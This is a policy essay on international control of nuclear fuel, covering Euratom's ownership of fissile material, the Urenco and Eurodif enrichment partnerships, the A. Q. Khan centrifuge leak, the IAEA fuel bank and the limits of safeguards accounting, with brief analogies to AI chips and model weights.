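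The two technical mistakes were connected. Nuclear Policy 101 explains that the consultants expected uranium to be so scarce that a power industry would have to run largely on plutonium bred in reactors. They therefore relied on denaturing for plutonium, the material in which it worked least well.

If an activity is banned only after countries have been allowed to carry it out, violations reveal much less about who is seeking a weapon. Suppose the Authority had licensed national power reactors for ten years and then learned that their fuel could be used in weapons. It could ban the reactors, but every country that had one would then be in violation, most of them because they wanted electricity. Having a reactor would reveal almost nothing about who wanted a bomb until the honest owners had given theirs up. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* raised the problem of how to withdraw safe activities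 from national hands if new discoveries showed them to be dangerous, but it offered no method, only confidence that one could be devised. It would be prudent to ban too much at first and relax the ban later, although governments that want the benefits will press for the opposite.

### A flat ban gives the same signal

The argument so far also holds without an international owner. If nobody may enrich uranium, an enrichment plant is a violation wherever inspectors find it, and the table's figures for the monopoly apply unchanged. A ban might even make the search easier, because there would be no lawful plants from which to divert material and no lawful trade in specialised equipment to serve as cover for a secret programme.

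However, the ban has to cover the activity as well as the weapon. Under the weapons ban that Gromyko wanted first, countries could have kept enrichment plants and reactors, and it would still have been unclear what the plants were for.

Besides its argument about curiosity, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* made a practical objection to a ban. It said that trying to outlaw atomic energy "in all of its forms", with "an army of inspectors roaming the earth" to enforce the ban, would exhaust everyone and "provide no security". This seems to conflict with the report's view that an operation that should not exist is far easier to detect than the misuse of a lawful one. The best explanation is that the objection was to a total ban. Such a ban would cover hospitals that used radioactive tracers and universities with small research reactors, so a great many people would have harmless reasons to break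 it. A ban on only mining, enrichment and plutonium production would avoid most of that trouble.

Banning the dangerous plants would still mean giving up the safe power reactors, which depended on them for fuel and would never open without them. Adding an international owner to the prohibition keeps the technology's benefits available and provides the technical knowledge that comes from running the plants. In 1946 the main benefit was the hope of future electricity. Once factories and cities depend on a technology, a ban does much more harm and the case for an international owner is stronger.

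A violation can also be stronger evidence of a weapons program if countries have another way to get the benefits of the banned activity. A country short of coal might build a forbidden reactor just for electricity. If several did so, discovering one would be weaker evidence of a bomb. An international body that sold them electricity on fair terms would remove that reason to build, unless they thought their rivals controlled the supply and might cut it off.

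### After the alarm

Members of Baruch's delegation complained that the consultants had designed only a warning device. Lilienthal agreed, but he and Acheson replied that absolute security was unattainable. The consultants expected a violation to lead to war. Wu recounts that one of them imagined a ruler of "Ruritania" who sends soldiers to seize a plant and strip the denaturant from its fuel. The ruler would need about a year to make a bomb. Meanwhile, the other countries would get no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, declare war and bomb the plant with ordinary explosives. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months, and wanted the punishment settled in advance. The groups around Acheson and Lilienthal unanimously opposed this as unworkable.

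The story assumes that the other countries will fight. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, questioned that kind of assumption. His paper *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) examined the likelihood that the risk of detection would deter a government only if it feared that the consequences would outweigh its gains. In an article the next year, which Roberts summarises, Iklé separated responses that merely restore the earlier military balance from those that leave the violator worse off. A government that expects only the first kind has little to lose by cheating, because getting caught would just put it back where it began. The second kind deters better, but it requires the injured countries to spend more on their militaries and risk a faster arms race.

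A clear ban on the activity itself helps at this stage because it leaves the accused government with fewer excuses. The government can deny that an enrichment plant exists or dispute what the plant does, but it cannot admit to having one and defend it as peaceful. Roberts suspected that governments sometimes found it more convenient to argue with the United States about its evidence than to join in punishing a violator. A clear rule gives them less to argue about, but it does not give them a reason to care about the violation. In the disputes of the 1990s, Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in bringing North Korea back into compliance, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq. The violations did not threaten them directly, and Roberts thought that cheating of this kind might never produce a coalition willing to act.

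## What does legal ownership of nuclear fuel achieve in Euratom?

Governments never set up the Atomic Development Authority, but in March 1957, eleven years after the consultants proposed it, Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to let an international body own nuclear fuel. Their treaty created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, whose membership has since grown with that of the European Union. Euratom owns the fuel but doesn't run the power stations that burn it or the plants that make it, so it is a rare test of international ownership without international operation. Judging by its record, legal ownership alone adds very little control. Euratom's useful powers are its inspections and its right to sign or refuse supply contracts.

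### An owner with few of an owner's rights

The European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) deals with property in Articles 86 to 91. Under Article 86, "special fissile materials shall be the property of the Community". The term covers plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium, and Euratom becomes the owner when a member state, company or person produces or imports them. Article 91 leaves the ownership of natural uranium, reactors and enrichment plants to national law.

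The narrow scope of Euratom's ownership was a compromise. CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials* describes a long dispute between France and West Germany over who should own fissile material. France would accept only three exceptions to a Euratom monopoly on supply. Heads of government settled the dispute in February 1957 by limiting Euratom's ownership to the "special" materials.

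An owner can normally use a thing, keep other people from using it, and profit if its value rises. Euratom has almost none of these rights over the fuel it owns. Article 87 gives anyone who has properly acquired the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the treaty's rules on inspection, supply and health. The holder may therefore consume the fuel without Euratom's permission. Under Article 89 the holder also keeps any gain in value and bears any loss.

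Euratom records its ownership of nuclear fuel in a Special Fissile Materials Financial Account. Suppose a utility imports enriched uranium worth €40 million. Euratom credits the utility with €40 million, because the uranium has become Euratom's property, and debits it €40 million, because the uranium stays in the utility's hands. The entries cancel, so no money moves. If the uranium's value falls to €30 million, the utility bears the loss. If the utility then hands the uranium over to Euratom, it receives a new credit, which it can demand in cash, so on this reading of the rules Euratom would have to pay for fuel it already owned.

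Euratom neither owns nor inspects material intended for defence while it is being specially processed for that purpose or after it goes to a military establishment. Article 84 exempts this material from safeguards, the treaty's word for its system of accounting and inspection, and Article 86 gives Euratom ownership only of material that is subject to safeguards.

### One batch of uranium, from supplier to reactor

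Article 52 created a Supply Agency to give all users equal access to fuel. The Agency has first claim on ores, natural uranium and special fissile materials produced in the member states (a "right of option"), and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts, including for imports. It may not treat users differently because of how they plan to use the material, unless the use is unlawful or breaks a condition set by a foreign supplier. It reports to the European Commission, which also employs the inspectors. The Agency has 17 staff, according to the European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)*.

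Suppose a Belgian utility wants to buy enriched uranium from an American company. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Rules of the Supply Agency of the European Atomic Energy Community* (2021) let the utility choose its supplier and negotiate the price freely. The two companies sign the contract and send it to the Agency, which normally has ten working days to sign or refuse. Without the Agency's signature, the contract is void. The utility pays the supplier, and Euratom becomes the owner when the uranium is imported.

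The utility next sends the uranium to a factory that makes it into fuel rods. Because the material will return to the same customer, the parties only have to notify the Agency of this contract. The factory must keep records, which Euratom's inspectors can check on site. The rods then go to the power station, where the inspectors check that the utility is using them as it declared. Euratom also owns the plutonium that forms in the reactor. The utility can use it for its own needs or, if the Agency authorises it, store it.

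| Stage | Legal owner | Holder | Who decides on use and bears the cost | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before import | American supplier | American supplier | American supplier | Authorities outside Euratom |
| At the fuel factory | Euratom | Factory | Utility | Euratom |
| In the reactor | Euratom | Utility | Utility | Euratom |
| In storage after use | Euratom | Utility or a storage company | Utility, with the Agency's authorisation to store | Euratom |

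The IAEA also inspects, under separate agreements. If the utility had bought natural uranium instead, it would have owned the uranium outright until an enrichment plant turned it into special fissile material. That plant might belong to a company that several states own jointly.

Euratom doesn't guard the nuclear materials it owns either. Hansard (1979) records the British energy secretary, Tony Benn, telling Parliament that his government had a clear responsibility to protect nuclear materials in the United Kingdom, even though Euratom owned them at the time.

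### How France went around the Agency

The founders had expected uranium to be scarce. By the 1960s there was a surplus, and the United States was selling enriched uranium cheaply. The Agency had also limited its own role from the start. Its 1960 rules let a company negotiate a purchase of natural uranium with any supplier, and the contract took effect unless the Agency objected within eight days.

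The treaty allowed the Council of member governments to confirm or replace the supply chapter after seven years. When the Council had done neither by the end of 1964, France decided that the chapter had lapsed. Its atomic energy commission then made several deals without telling the Agency. According to the European Court of Justice's *Case 7/71* (1971), the commission bought 3,555 kilograms of slightly enriched uranium from a German centre, some plutonium from Canada and 116 kilograms of plutonium from the Italian state electricity company. It also supplied about 2,000 kilograms of enriched uranium to an Italian research body.

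Euratom presumably already owned the Italian plutonium when the electricity company sold it, but ownership did not alert Euratom to the sale. The Commission learned of the deals in 1968 from its "supervisory department", the judgment's term for what was probably the safeguards service. If so, Euratom found out through inspection what had happened to its property.

France told the Court that the supply rules had always been "purely formal". It said that the Agency had never bought natural uranium for several users together, and that the Americans dictated the terms for enriched uranium, even requiring the name of each user and the purpose of each purchase. France added that safeguards could work perfectly well without the supply chapter. The Commission replied that supply, supervision and ownership formed a "triptych", and that the supply rules were an indispensable part of it. It also argued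 that the Agency's work strengthened European buyers' position against a dominant seller.

The European Court of Justice ruled for the Commission in December 1971. It accepted that the Agency had not established a market price by balancing supply and demand, but held that the Agency still helped to give users equal access to fuel. It also held that the rules remained binding even if the market had made them less necessary, and that member states cannot take back powers they have transferred to the Community unless the treaty expressly provides for it. France had to pay the legal costs, but it paid no fine and gave up no material because the Commission had asked only for a declaration.

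### When the Agency says no

Later disputes showed that the Agency could cause companies trouble by refusing to act. In one, the Portuguese uranium producer ENU was in financial difficulty because prices were too low to cover its costs. According to the legal database Lexploria, ENU asked the Agency in 1987 and 1988 to use its right of option on 350 tonnes of uranium concentrate. The Agency called the problem serious but did not buy. In *ENU v Commission* (1993), the European Court of Justice treated this reply as an implied refusal, which ENU could challenge before the Commission. The litigation went on until 1997. ENU had understood the right of option as a promise to rescue producers, but the Agency was reluctant to use it that way.

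A German utility, Kernkraftwerke Lippe-Ems, had the opposite complaint. It had found uranium it wanted to buy, and sent the contract to the Agency in November 1993. The Agency must meet orders unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it, and the dispute raised the question of whether its policy of diversifying Europe's sources counted as one. The European Commission rejected the utility's applications in its *Commission Decision of 21 February 1994*, and the utility took the case as far as the Court of Justice, which gave judgment in 1999. Under the 2021 rules, the Agency can still object to any contract that might prejudice the treaty's objectives, but it must give reasons, and the parties can appeal to the Commission.

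The same concern about sources now applies to Russia. Several EU countries have Soviet-designed VVER reactors, which long depended on Russian fuel. World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* quotes the Agency's finding that by the end of 2025 every EU operator of these reactors had a contract for fuel from a supplier outside Russia. The broader figures are mixed:

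| Russian supply to the EU | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, tonnes | 3,419 | 2,185 | 2,346 |
| Share of natural uranium | 23.45 per cent | 15.63 per cent | 15.98 per cent |
| Enrichment, million separative work units | – | 2.45 | 2.735 |
| Share of enrichment | – | 23.6 per cent | 22.6 per cent |

The earlier uranium figures come from the Agency's annual report, as cited by the blogger vaee in *The European Union reduces its dependency on nuclear fuel supply from Russia*. The enrichment figures come from S&P Global's *EU enriched uranium imports from Russia rise* (2026) and are in the industry's standard unit of enrichment work. Most of the fall in Russian uranium deliveries came in 2024, and deliveries rose again in 2025. In the first four months of 2026, the EU imported Russian enriched uranium worth €163.5 million, up from €20.7 million a year earlier. Analysts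 told S&P Global that the increase probably reflected the timing of a few large deliveries.

It is hard to say how much of the change is due to the Agency. It collects market data, urges utilities to diversify and has to sign the new contracts. But the EU has not banned Russian enriched uranium, and the Agency's encouragement is not enough for a utility to switch fuel. Szegedi (2026), in *From Nuclear Spring to Fuel-Cycle Bottlenecks*, argues that diversification also depends on industrial capacity and on national regulators, who must license the new fuel for each type of reactor. Euratom's ownership seems to have made no difference. Enriched uranium becomes Euratom's property on import whether it comes from Russia or the United States, and this does not make Europe less dependent on the seller.

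### What title adds to inspection

There is a strong case that Euratom's ownership is nominal. Its inspectors have access at all times to the places, data and people they need for safeguards. This right doesn't depend on ownership, because it applies equally to ores and natural uranium, which Euratom doesn't own. The heaviest penalty doesn't depend on ownership either. If a company breaks the safeguards rules, the treaty lets the Commission take away its natural uranium as well as its special fissile material.

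Inspection also covers more than ownership does. By definition, Euratom owns only material that is already under safeguards, but some safeguarded material does not belong to it, such as uranium that a foreign company sends to Europe for enrichment and then takes home. A Brazilian company, INB, learned this when it tried to recover uranium that it had leased to an American trader, which later went bankrupt. The uranium had been enriched in Germany. According to Nuclear Engineering International, INB argued that the uranium had remained under Community control and ownership because nobody had asked the Commission's permission to export it. In 2006 the Court held that no permission was necessary.

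The other view is that the title has legal force even if Euratom rarely uses it. No member state can reclaim the fuel as national property by passing a law, and only a unanimous Council can adjust the ownership rules. The judgment against France supports this view, since the Court refused to treat provisions as repealed because they had gone unused. Euratom also has legal standing in international negotiations. In 1978 Belgium asked the Court about a draft IAEA convention on protecting nuclear material, and the Court answered in Ruling 1/78 (European Court of Justice, *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 1978). Benn told Parliament that his advisers understood the ruling to mean that the Community would have to join its member states in accepting the convention.

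These are real legal effects, but they do not show that ownership improves control. An organisation with power to make rules and inspect could claim a place in negotiations without owning anything, and a treaty could make its powers just as hard to repeal. The leasing plan of 1946 would have given the Atomic Development Authority more leverage because it would also have run the plants that made the fuel. If a reactor operator broke the terms, the Authority could simply have withheld the next load. Euratom's members buy their fuel from companies and foreign states, so Euratom has no next load to withhold, although its Agency can refuse to sign for one. (An international body that took title to AI chips, but left companies an unlimited right to use them, would be in a similar position.)

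### Title in a crisis, and the French bomb

If fuel ran short, the Agency could suspend free negotiation and match orders to supplies itself. Foreign customers would then have to wait until users in the Community had what they needed. Under the 2021 rules, the Agency must first publish a formal decision, a condition for using this centralised procedure "exceptionally" (Euratom Supply Agency, 2022). The treaty also allows the Commission to build up emergency stocks. These powers also cover natural uranium, so they don't depend on legal ownership.

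Even if one utility had years of enriched uranium in store and another was about to shut down for lack of it, Euratom could not easily use its title to move the fuel, because the first utility has an unlimited right to use what it holds. The Commission can require companies to deposit surplus fissile material with the Agency, but only material that they have recovered or obtained as a by-product and are not using, and it must return the deposit as soon as they ask. To redistribute any other fuel against the holder's will, Euratom would probably need the Council to change the rules unanimously, and the holder's country could veto the change.

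Legal ownership would face a harder test if a government seized plutonium from a civil plant. If the government kept inspectors out, the Commission could ask the President of the Court for an order, who would decide within three days. In an emergency, the Commission could issue the order itself. Under the treaty, the inspectors' access would then depend on the government's own authorities. Euratom would have a good legal claim to the plutonium but no staff at the plant to keep control of it.

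The government might not even need to break Euratom's rules. Under Article 77, inspectors check that nobody diverts material from its "intended uses as declared by the users". A user who declares a military purpose and follows the procedure has not diverted anything. Euratom's ownership of the fuel does not itself prohibit military use. Other treaties forbid most member states to make nuclear weapons, and foreign suppliers can require peaceful use, a condition Euratom must then enforce.

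This is why Euratom did not constrain the French weapons programme. France tested its first bomb in February 1960, less than four months before the Supply Agency began work, and later built its own enrichment plant. In Case 7/71, the Commission said the plant served France's military programme, while France said it wanted to avoid depending on a foreign monopoly. The treaty did not forbid the plant on either account. In *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (2005), the European Court of Justice ruled that military installations fall outside the treaty altogether.

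## What has joint ownership of enrichment plants prevented, and what has it spread?

Euratom owned fuel but no plants, whereas several countries jointly owned the plants of Urenco and Eurodif, two European enrichment companies founded in the early 1970s. The members got fuel without each building its own plant, and there is no public evidence that any of them took bomb material from a shared plant. But joint ownership did not stop outsiders, or even one of Eurodif's shareholders, from enriching uranium for themselves. Urenco also gave more people access to centrifuge designs, and one of them took what he learned to Pakistan.

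### Urenco's three partners

The consultants of 1946 had worried about inventions like the gas centrifuge, which can enrich uranium without a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge. A centrifuge is a cylinder that spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall. The gas nearer the centre, now slightly richer in uranium-235, passes to the next machine. Commercial plants use very large numbers of centrifuges, but a bomb-maker needs far fewer. The IAEA expert group report *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) estimates that enough machines to produce uranium for one bomb would fit in a good-sized conference room. The design is therefore at least as sensitive as the plant. The United States had been working with the British, Dutch and West Germans since 1960 to keep the design secret, according to Burr's *Maintain Impediments* (2019).

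Those three European countries were all developing centrifuges, and none expected to enrich uranium at a competitive price if it supplied only its own reactors. They signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970. The treaty text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971) entitled each government, or companies it nominated, to an equal interest in the joint enterprises. A Joint Committee, with one representative from each government, had to agree unanimously on where to build major plants, which exports to allow and who outside the three countries could receive the technology, while Urenco's managers ran the business.

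The treaty barred each partner from using centrifuges commercially outside the partnership. A partner that planned new commercial research had to offer it to the joint enterprise first and wait up to four months for an answer. But these rules bound only the three partners. The treaty also forbade Urenco to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs, though it did not stop Britain, which already had the bomb, from making such uranium elsewhere.

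Joint ownership kept one plant from being controlled by a single country. An enrichment plant in West Germany was politically sensitive at the time, so the first German-owned capacity was in the Netherlands, in a plant that the Dutch and Germans owned together and an international team operated. Urenco later built a plant at Gronau, in Germany.

The equal shares in each plant did not last. By the mid-1970s the host country provided two-thirds of the investment, and national ownership later rose to 90 per cent. Three national companies ran the business, and each country could design, build and operate centrifuges by itself. Urenco brought the plants back under single ownership and in 1993 divided the work, with plant design in Britain, manufacturing in the Netherlands and centrifuge research in Germany. The treaty lets a partner leave on a year's notice. The IAEA group thought a departing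 country could keep its existing plant running but would struggle to make centrifuges for a new one. The 1993 division of work probably restrains the partners more than their shares do, and it came more than 20 years after the treaty.

### How Khan reached the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined the Dutch firm FDO, a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner, in 1972. According to *Part 1: the Khan Affair* (2021), a summary of a British government file, he received secret documents through a misunderstanding, although his clearance did not cover them. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that the Dutch were to produce at Almelo. He took documents home, where his wife helped to translate them, and he asked staff to photograph drawings. He was removed from the project over security concerns in 1975 and returned that year to Pakistan, where he continued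 to ask Urenco's staff and contractors for information.

The partnership's rules barred anyone from outside the three partner countries from seeing confidential information unless the Joint Committee agreed. According to Hansard, the British energy minister Norman Lamont told Parliament in December 1979 that nobody had asked the committee to clear Khan or told it that he had left for Pakistan. The committee learned of the apparent breach only long afterwards. The three governments had agreed on minimum security standards, but each was responsible for applying them at home.

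The delay may have helped Pakistan. Tam Dalyell, the MP who had called the debate, argued that if the British had known about Khan, they might have realised sooner why Pakistan wanted high-frequency inverters, which power centrifuges. Inverters also have ordinary industrial uses, and Britain did not control their export until November 1978.

The Dutch authorities never established in court what Khan had taken. The official inquiry could not prove that he had deliberately taken or passed on secrets, but thought it plausible that Pakistan had gained through him (quoted in Kernenergie in Nederland, *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*). A Dutch court convicted him of espionage in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years in prison. The conviction was overturned in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). The consequences are less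 disputed. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) traces secret programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran to the centrifuge technology he stole.

Joint ownership was only partly to blame. The Dutch had a centrifuge programme before Urenco existed, and a careless contractor could have lost Dutch designs even without the partnership. But Khan translated a German design, which was at Almelo because the partners were pooling their work. The safety of Germany's secrets therefore depended on Dutch security, and the Joint Committee depended on the Dutch to report their own failure. The committee later arranged regular reports from the security authorities of all three countries. An international operator might have put security under one office, but if it recruited from many countries, as the consultants of 1946 intended, it would also have had more people like Khan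 to vet. The theft of a design, like the theft of model weights, can easily go unnoticed.

### Machines without their designs

Urenco and the French company Areva later shared centrifuges under a "black box" arrangement, in which the operator receives working machines but not their design. Urenco transferred its centrifuge technology to the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which does the research and makes the machines. The 2005 Treaty of Cardiff between France and the three Almelo governments allowed Areva to own half of ETC. Areva could then use the machines to replace Eurodif's ageing plant, but the treaty entitled ETC's shareholders only to the classified information they needed for safe operation, so owning half the company gave Areva no general right to see the designs.

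The black-box arrangement has exceptions. Hibbs and Rengifo found that ETC had given limited design information to people building centrifuges for the plants and to American regulators, who had to judge whether Urenco's plant in New Mexico was safe. Every new host country is likely to need similar exceptions.

Five governments signed an agreement in 2011 on further plants in the United States, published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Establishment, Construction and Operation of Uranium Enrichment Installations using Gas Centrifuge Technology* (2012). Anyone who handles the classified information needs clearance from their own government and approval from the American agency or its European counterpart. If information goes missing, the agency on that side must tell the other without delay, which the Dutch had failed to do in Khan's case. The agreement also limits the technology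 to peaceful uses and forbids the United States to pass it to any country outside the agreement.

Black-box rules can work when a few friendly governments control the only good source of the centrifuges. They don't help with designs that have already leaked. They also protect only the design, so a host that took over a plant would still have the centrifuges.

### Iran's tenth of Eurodif

France founded Eurodif in 1973 with Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran as partners, and built a single plant, on French soil, that used the older diffusion method. France operated the plant and from the start kept the design of its porous barriers secret from the other countries. They contributed money in return for a share of the enriched uranium.

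Iran held its share of Eurodif through Sofidif, a French-Iranian company. According to the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007), Iran owned 40 per cent of Sofidif, which owned 25 per cent of Eurodif, so Iran's indirect share was 10 per cent. The Shah had also lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, which entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the output. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* reports that Iran paid another $180 million for future enrichment in 1977, and that after the 1979 revolution the new government, which at first had no interest in nuclear power, cancelled the agreement and stopped paying.

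Iran then wanted its loan back with interest, and France wanted payment for the enrichment the Shah had ordered. They settled at the end of 1991, when Iran received $1.6 billion and kept its indirect share. By then Iran wanted nuclear power again and asked for enriched uranium under the old contract. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and delivered nothing. In 2007 the French foreign ministry said the 1991 settlement gave Iran no access to technology and no right to enriched uranium. By that time France was also withholding Iran's dividends because of UN sanctions.

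Iranian officials have used the episode to argue that Iran can't rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium itself. They leave out that Iran had first cancelled the deal and stopped paying. But the complaint is partly justified. Iran's tenth of the company had become just a financial investment, because it gave Iran no practical way to get fuel once the host refused to deliver it, and the other shareholders had no plant of their own from which to supply it.

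Eurodif mostly worked for France's European partners, though Italy had committed to taking more fuel than it could use. It protected its technology more strictly than Urenco did, and Iran learned nothing from it about how to enrich uranium. The centrifuges Iran eventually used were based on Urenco's technology, which it obtained through Khan. Eurodif had not required Iran to give up enrichment at home, and a share in a diffusion plant could not prevent Iran from buying centrifuges elsewhere.

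Russia tried to add that missing condition in the mid-2000s by proposing that Iran renounce enrichment and join a company that would enrich uranium on Russian soil. Iran's replies were mixed. The offer would have left Iran dependent on a foreign plant, and Iran had cited its experience with Eurodif as its reason for wanting an alternative to one.

### Making shared plants more attractive

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, suggested in 2003 that civil programmes use weapons-usable material only under multilateral control. He appointed the expert group the following year to study the options. Its report, which the agency circulated in February 2005 as INFCIRC/640, judged arrangements by whether they kept weapons from spreading and whether they assured countries of fuel. The group proposed five approaches, to be introduced gradually:

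1. Strengthen the existing market with long-term contracts and government backing.
2. Create international supply guarantees, with the IAEA perhaps administering a fuel bank.
3. Encourage countries to convert national plants voluntarily into multinational ones.
4. Build new plants under joint ownership or management.
5. Develop stronger multilateral arrangements by region or continent if nuclear power expands.

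The experts preferred the Urenco model for partners that already had the technology and the Eurodif model when most partners lacked it. They expected Eurodif's model to appeal mainly to countries that wanted fuel and had little interest in managing a plant. They thought foreign staff would make cheating harder to hide and might deter a host from seizing a plant, but could also take know-how home.

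The IAEA group did not recommend an immediate ban on national plants. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives countries in good standing a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the group thought a rule confining enrichment to multinational plants would change that bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons would probably accept such a rule only if it applied to everyone and the nuclear powers took further steps towards disarmament. The group therefore regarded shared plants as an addition to inspection and export controls, which it called the primary technical barriers.

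The IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in December 2010, and the agency took delivery of the uranium in late 2019. The IAEA owns up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, only about one full load for a large power reactor, and stores it at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Kazakhstan. The bank has no enrichment plant, so it does not spread enrichment technology.

A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, with no finding of diversion and no safeguards problem before the IAEA's board. It pays in advance, so that the IAEA can replace the uranium, and it may not enrich the fuel further without the agency's consent. It does not have to give up enrichment in general, although the experts of 2005 had expected countries with a supply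 guarantee to renounce enrichment plants, at least while their contracts lasted. Leaving out that condition made the bank easier for governments to accept. The bank gives them a reason not to build a plant, but does not oblige them to refrain. It could not have resolved the dispute with Iran in any case, because Iran's safeguards problems were before the board and made it ineligible to buy.

### A consortium for Iran

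In the spring of 2025, Iranian and American negotiators, with Oman mediating, considered a regional consortium in which Iran would enrich uranium with neighbours, possibly including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. They never settled who would own the plant, who would operate it or how much the neighbours would learn about the centrifuges. The main obstacle was the plant's location. Iranian officials wanted it in Iran and rejected the consortium as a substitute for Iran's own enrichment, while the American government wanted enrichment in Iran to end.

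A shared plant abroad would have left Iran dependent on a host that might refuse to deliver, as with Eurodif. A shared plant in Iran would have brought in foreign staff who might notice cheating, but the consortium might also have spread Iran's enrichment technology to neighbours that lacked it. If Iran had also kept its national plants, the foreign staff would have seen only part of its programme.

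Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next round of talks, and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment sites nine days later. No consortium has formed since, and later diplomacy has concentrated on the uranium Iran had already enriched. Harisi (2026), in *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*, reported that Iran had offered to dilute its highly enriched uranium and transfer it to a third party. But RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had ruled out any transfer abroad.

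### Shared ownership without a ban on other plants

| Arrangement | Who owned it | Who operated it | Who had the technology | Were other plants forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | Governments and companies in three countries | Urenco, through three national companies until 1993 | All three partners at first; ETC later | Only the partners' own commercial centrifuge plants outside the venture |
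| Eurodif | France, Italy, Belgium and Spain, with Iran through Sofidif | France | France | No |
| IAEA fuel bank | The IAEA owns the fuel | Ulba runs the store | No enrichment technology involved | No |
| Consortium discussed in 2025 | Iran and its neighbours, in shares never agreed | Never agreed | Iran already had centrifuges | Never agreed |

Joint ownership deserves some credit for the enrichment plants that its members did not build, but it is hard to say how much. Belgium, Italy and Spain also had economic reasons to buy from one large plant, and the European partners were allies with little reason to cheat one another. Iran was the hardest test, and the joint plant neither kept it as a customer nor stopped it from enriching uranium at home.

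None of the four arrangements offered the clear warning that the consultants of 1946 wanted from an international monopoly. Pakistan had signed neither the Treaty of Almelo nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so an enrichment plant there did not violate either treaty. Iran had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but enrichment there was not illegal in itself, and inspectors had to investigate what the government had concealed and why.

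If Pakistan and Iran had joined an exclusive project, whose members forbid the same activity everywhere else, their enrichment plants would have been violations. The ban would not have taken the designs back from Khan, but exporters who knew what the centrifuge parts were for could no longer have treated an order for them as ordinary business. Pakistan would have had little reason to join, since India had tested a nuclear device in 1974. Countries that did join would have had to rely on other people's plants for their fuel, and would have needed a stronger guarantee of supply than Iran's one-tenth stake in Eurodif or a fuel bank with enough uranium for one reactor load.

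## How well has inspection of national nuclear programmes worked?

Almost every country with a nuclear industry runs it nationally and lets the IAEA inspect at least part of it. The consultants of 1946 doubted that inspectors could prevent diversion from national plants, but diversion has been a smaller problem than governments avoiding inspection. As far as is publicly known, no country has built a bomb from material it secretly took from a plant under IAEA inspection. Governments that wanted bombs hid their plants, expelled the inspectors or never agreed to full inspection. This record is weaker evidence for inspection than it seems, because most of the inspected countries probably did not want to cheat.

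### What the inspectors check

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to sign a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The country declares all its nuclear material, and the agency audits the declaration. Plant operators record what arrives, leaves and remains in stock. Inspectors compare these records with the government's reports to the agency, then count, weigh and sample the material. They also check that the plant matches its declared design, according to a tutorial by NTI, an American nuclear security organisation.

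Between visits, cameras record the places where material could leave, and seals show whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors also wipe surfaces to collect dust, because a particle too small to see can reveal how far someone has enriched uranium. The laboratory work takes days or weeks, according to Georgia Tech.

The IAEA plans its inspections around the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also sets goals for how quickly inspectors should detect a diversion, based on how long a government would need to turn the material into bomb parts.

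| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20 per cent or more), fresh | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The plutonium threshold is not especially cautious. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg.

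### Ten bombs within the margin of error

Auditing a power station is fairly easy, because the fuel comes in assemblies that inspectors can count. It is much harder in a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. Accountants there work out a balance for each period:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The answer is almost never zero, because every measurement is slightly wrong. A plant that reprocesses 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, of which about 1 per cent is plutonium, would handle about 8,000 kg of plutonium. A measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

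The smallest diversion that inspectors could reliably detect is larger still. If the error has a standard deviation of 80 kg, and inspectors accept a false alarm in one out of 20 years without a diversion, they should raise the alarm when about 132 kg appears to be missing. They would then have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. Monthly balances would reduce the reliably detectable loss to about 22 kg, because the plant handles only about 667 kg in a month, but that is still nearly three significant quantities. Frequent stocktaking also disrupts production, and a badly calibrated instrument repeats its error every month.

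In 2003 Japan's government acknowledged that the plutonium measured at its Tokai reprocessing plant over 25 years was 206 kg less than the calculated amount. It attributed most of the difference to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium the spent fuel had contained.

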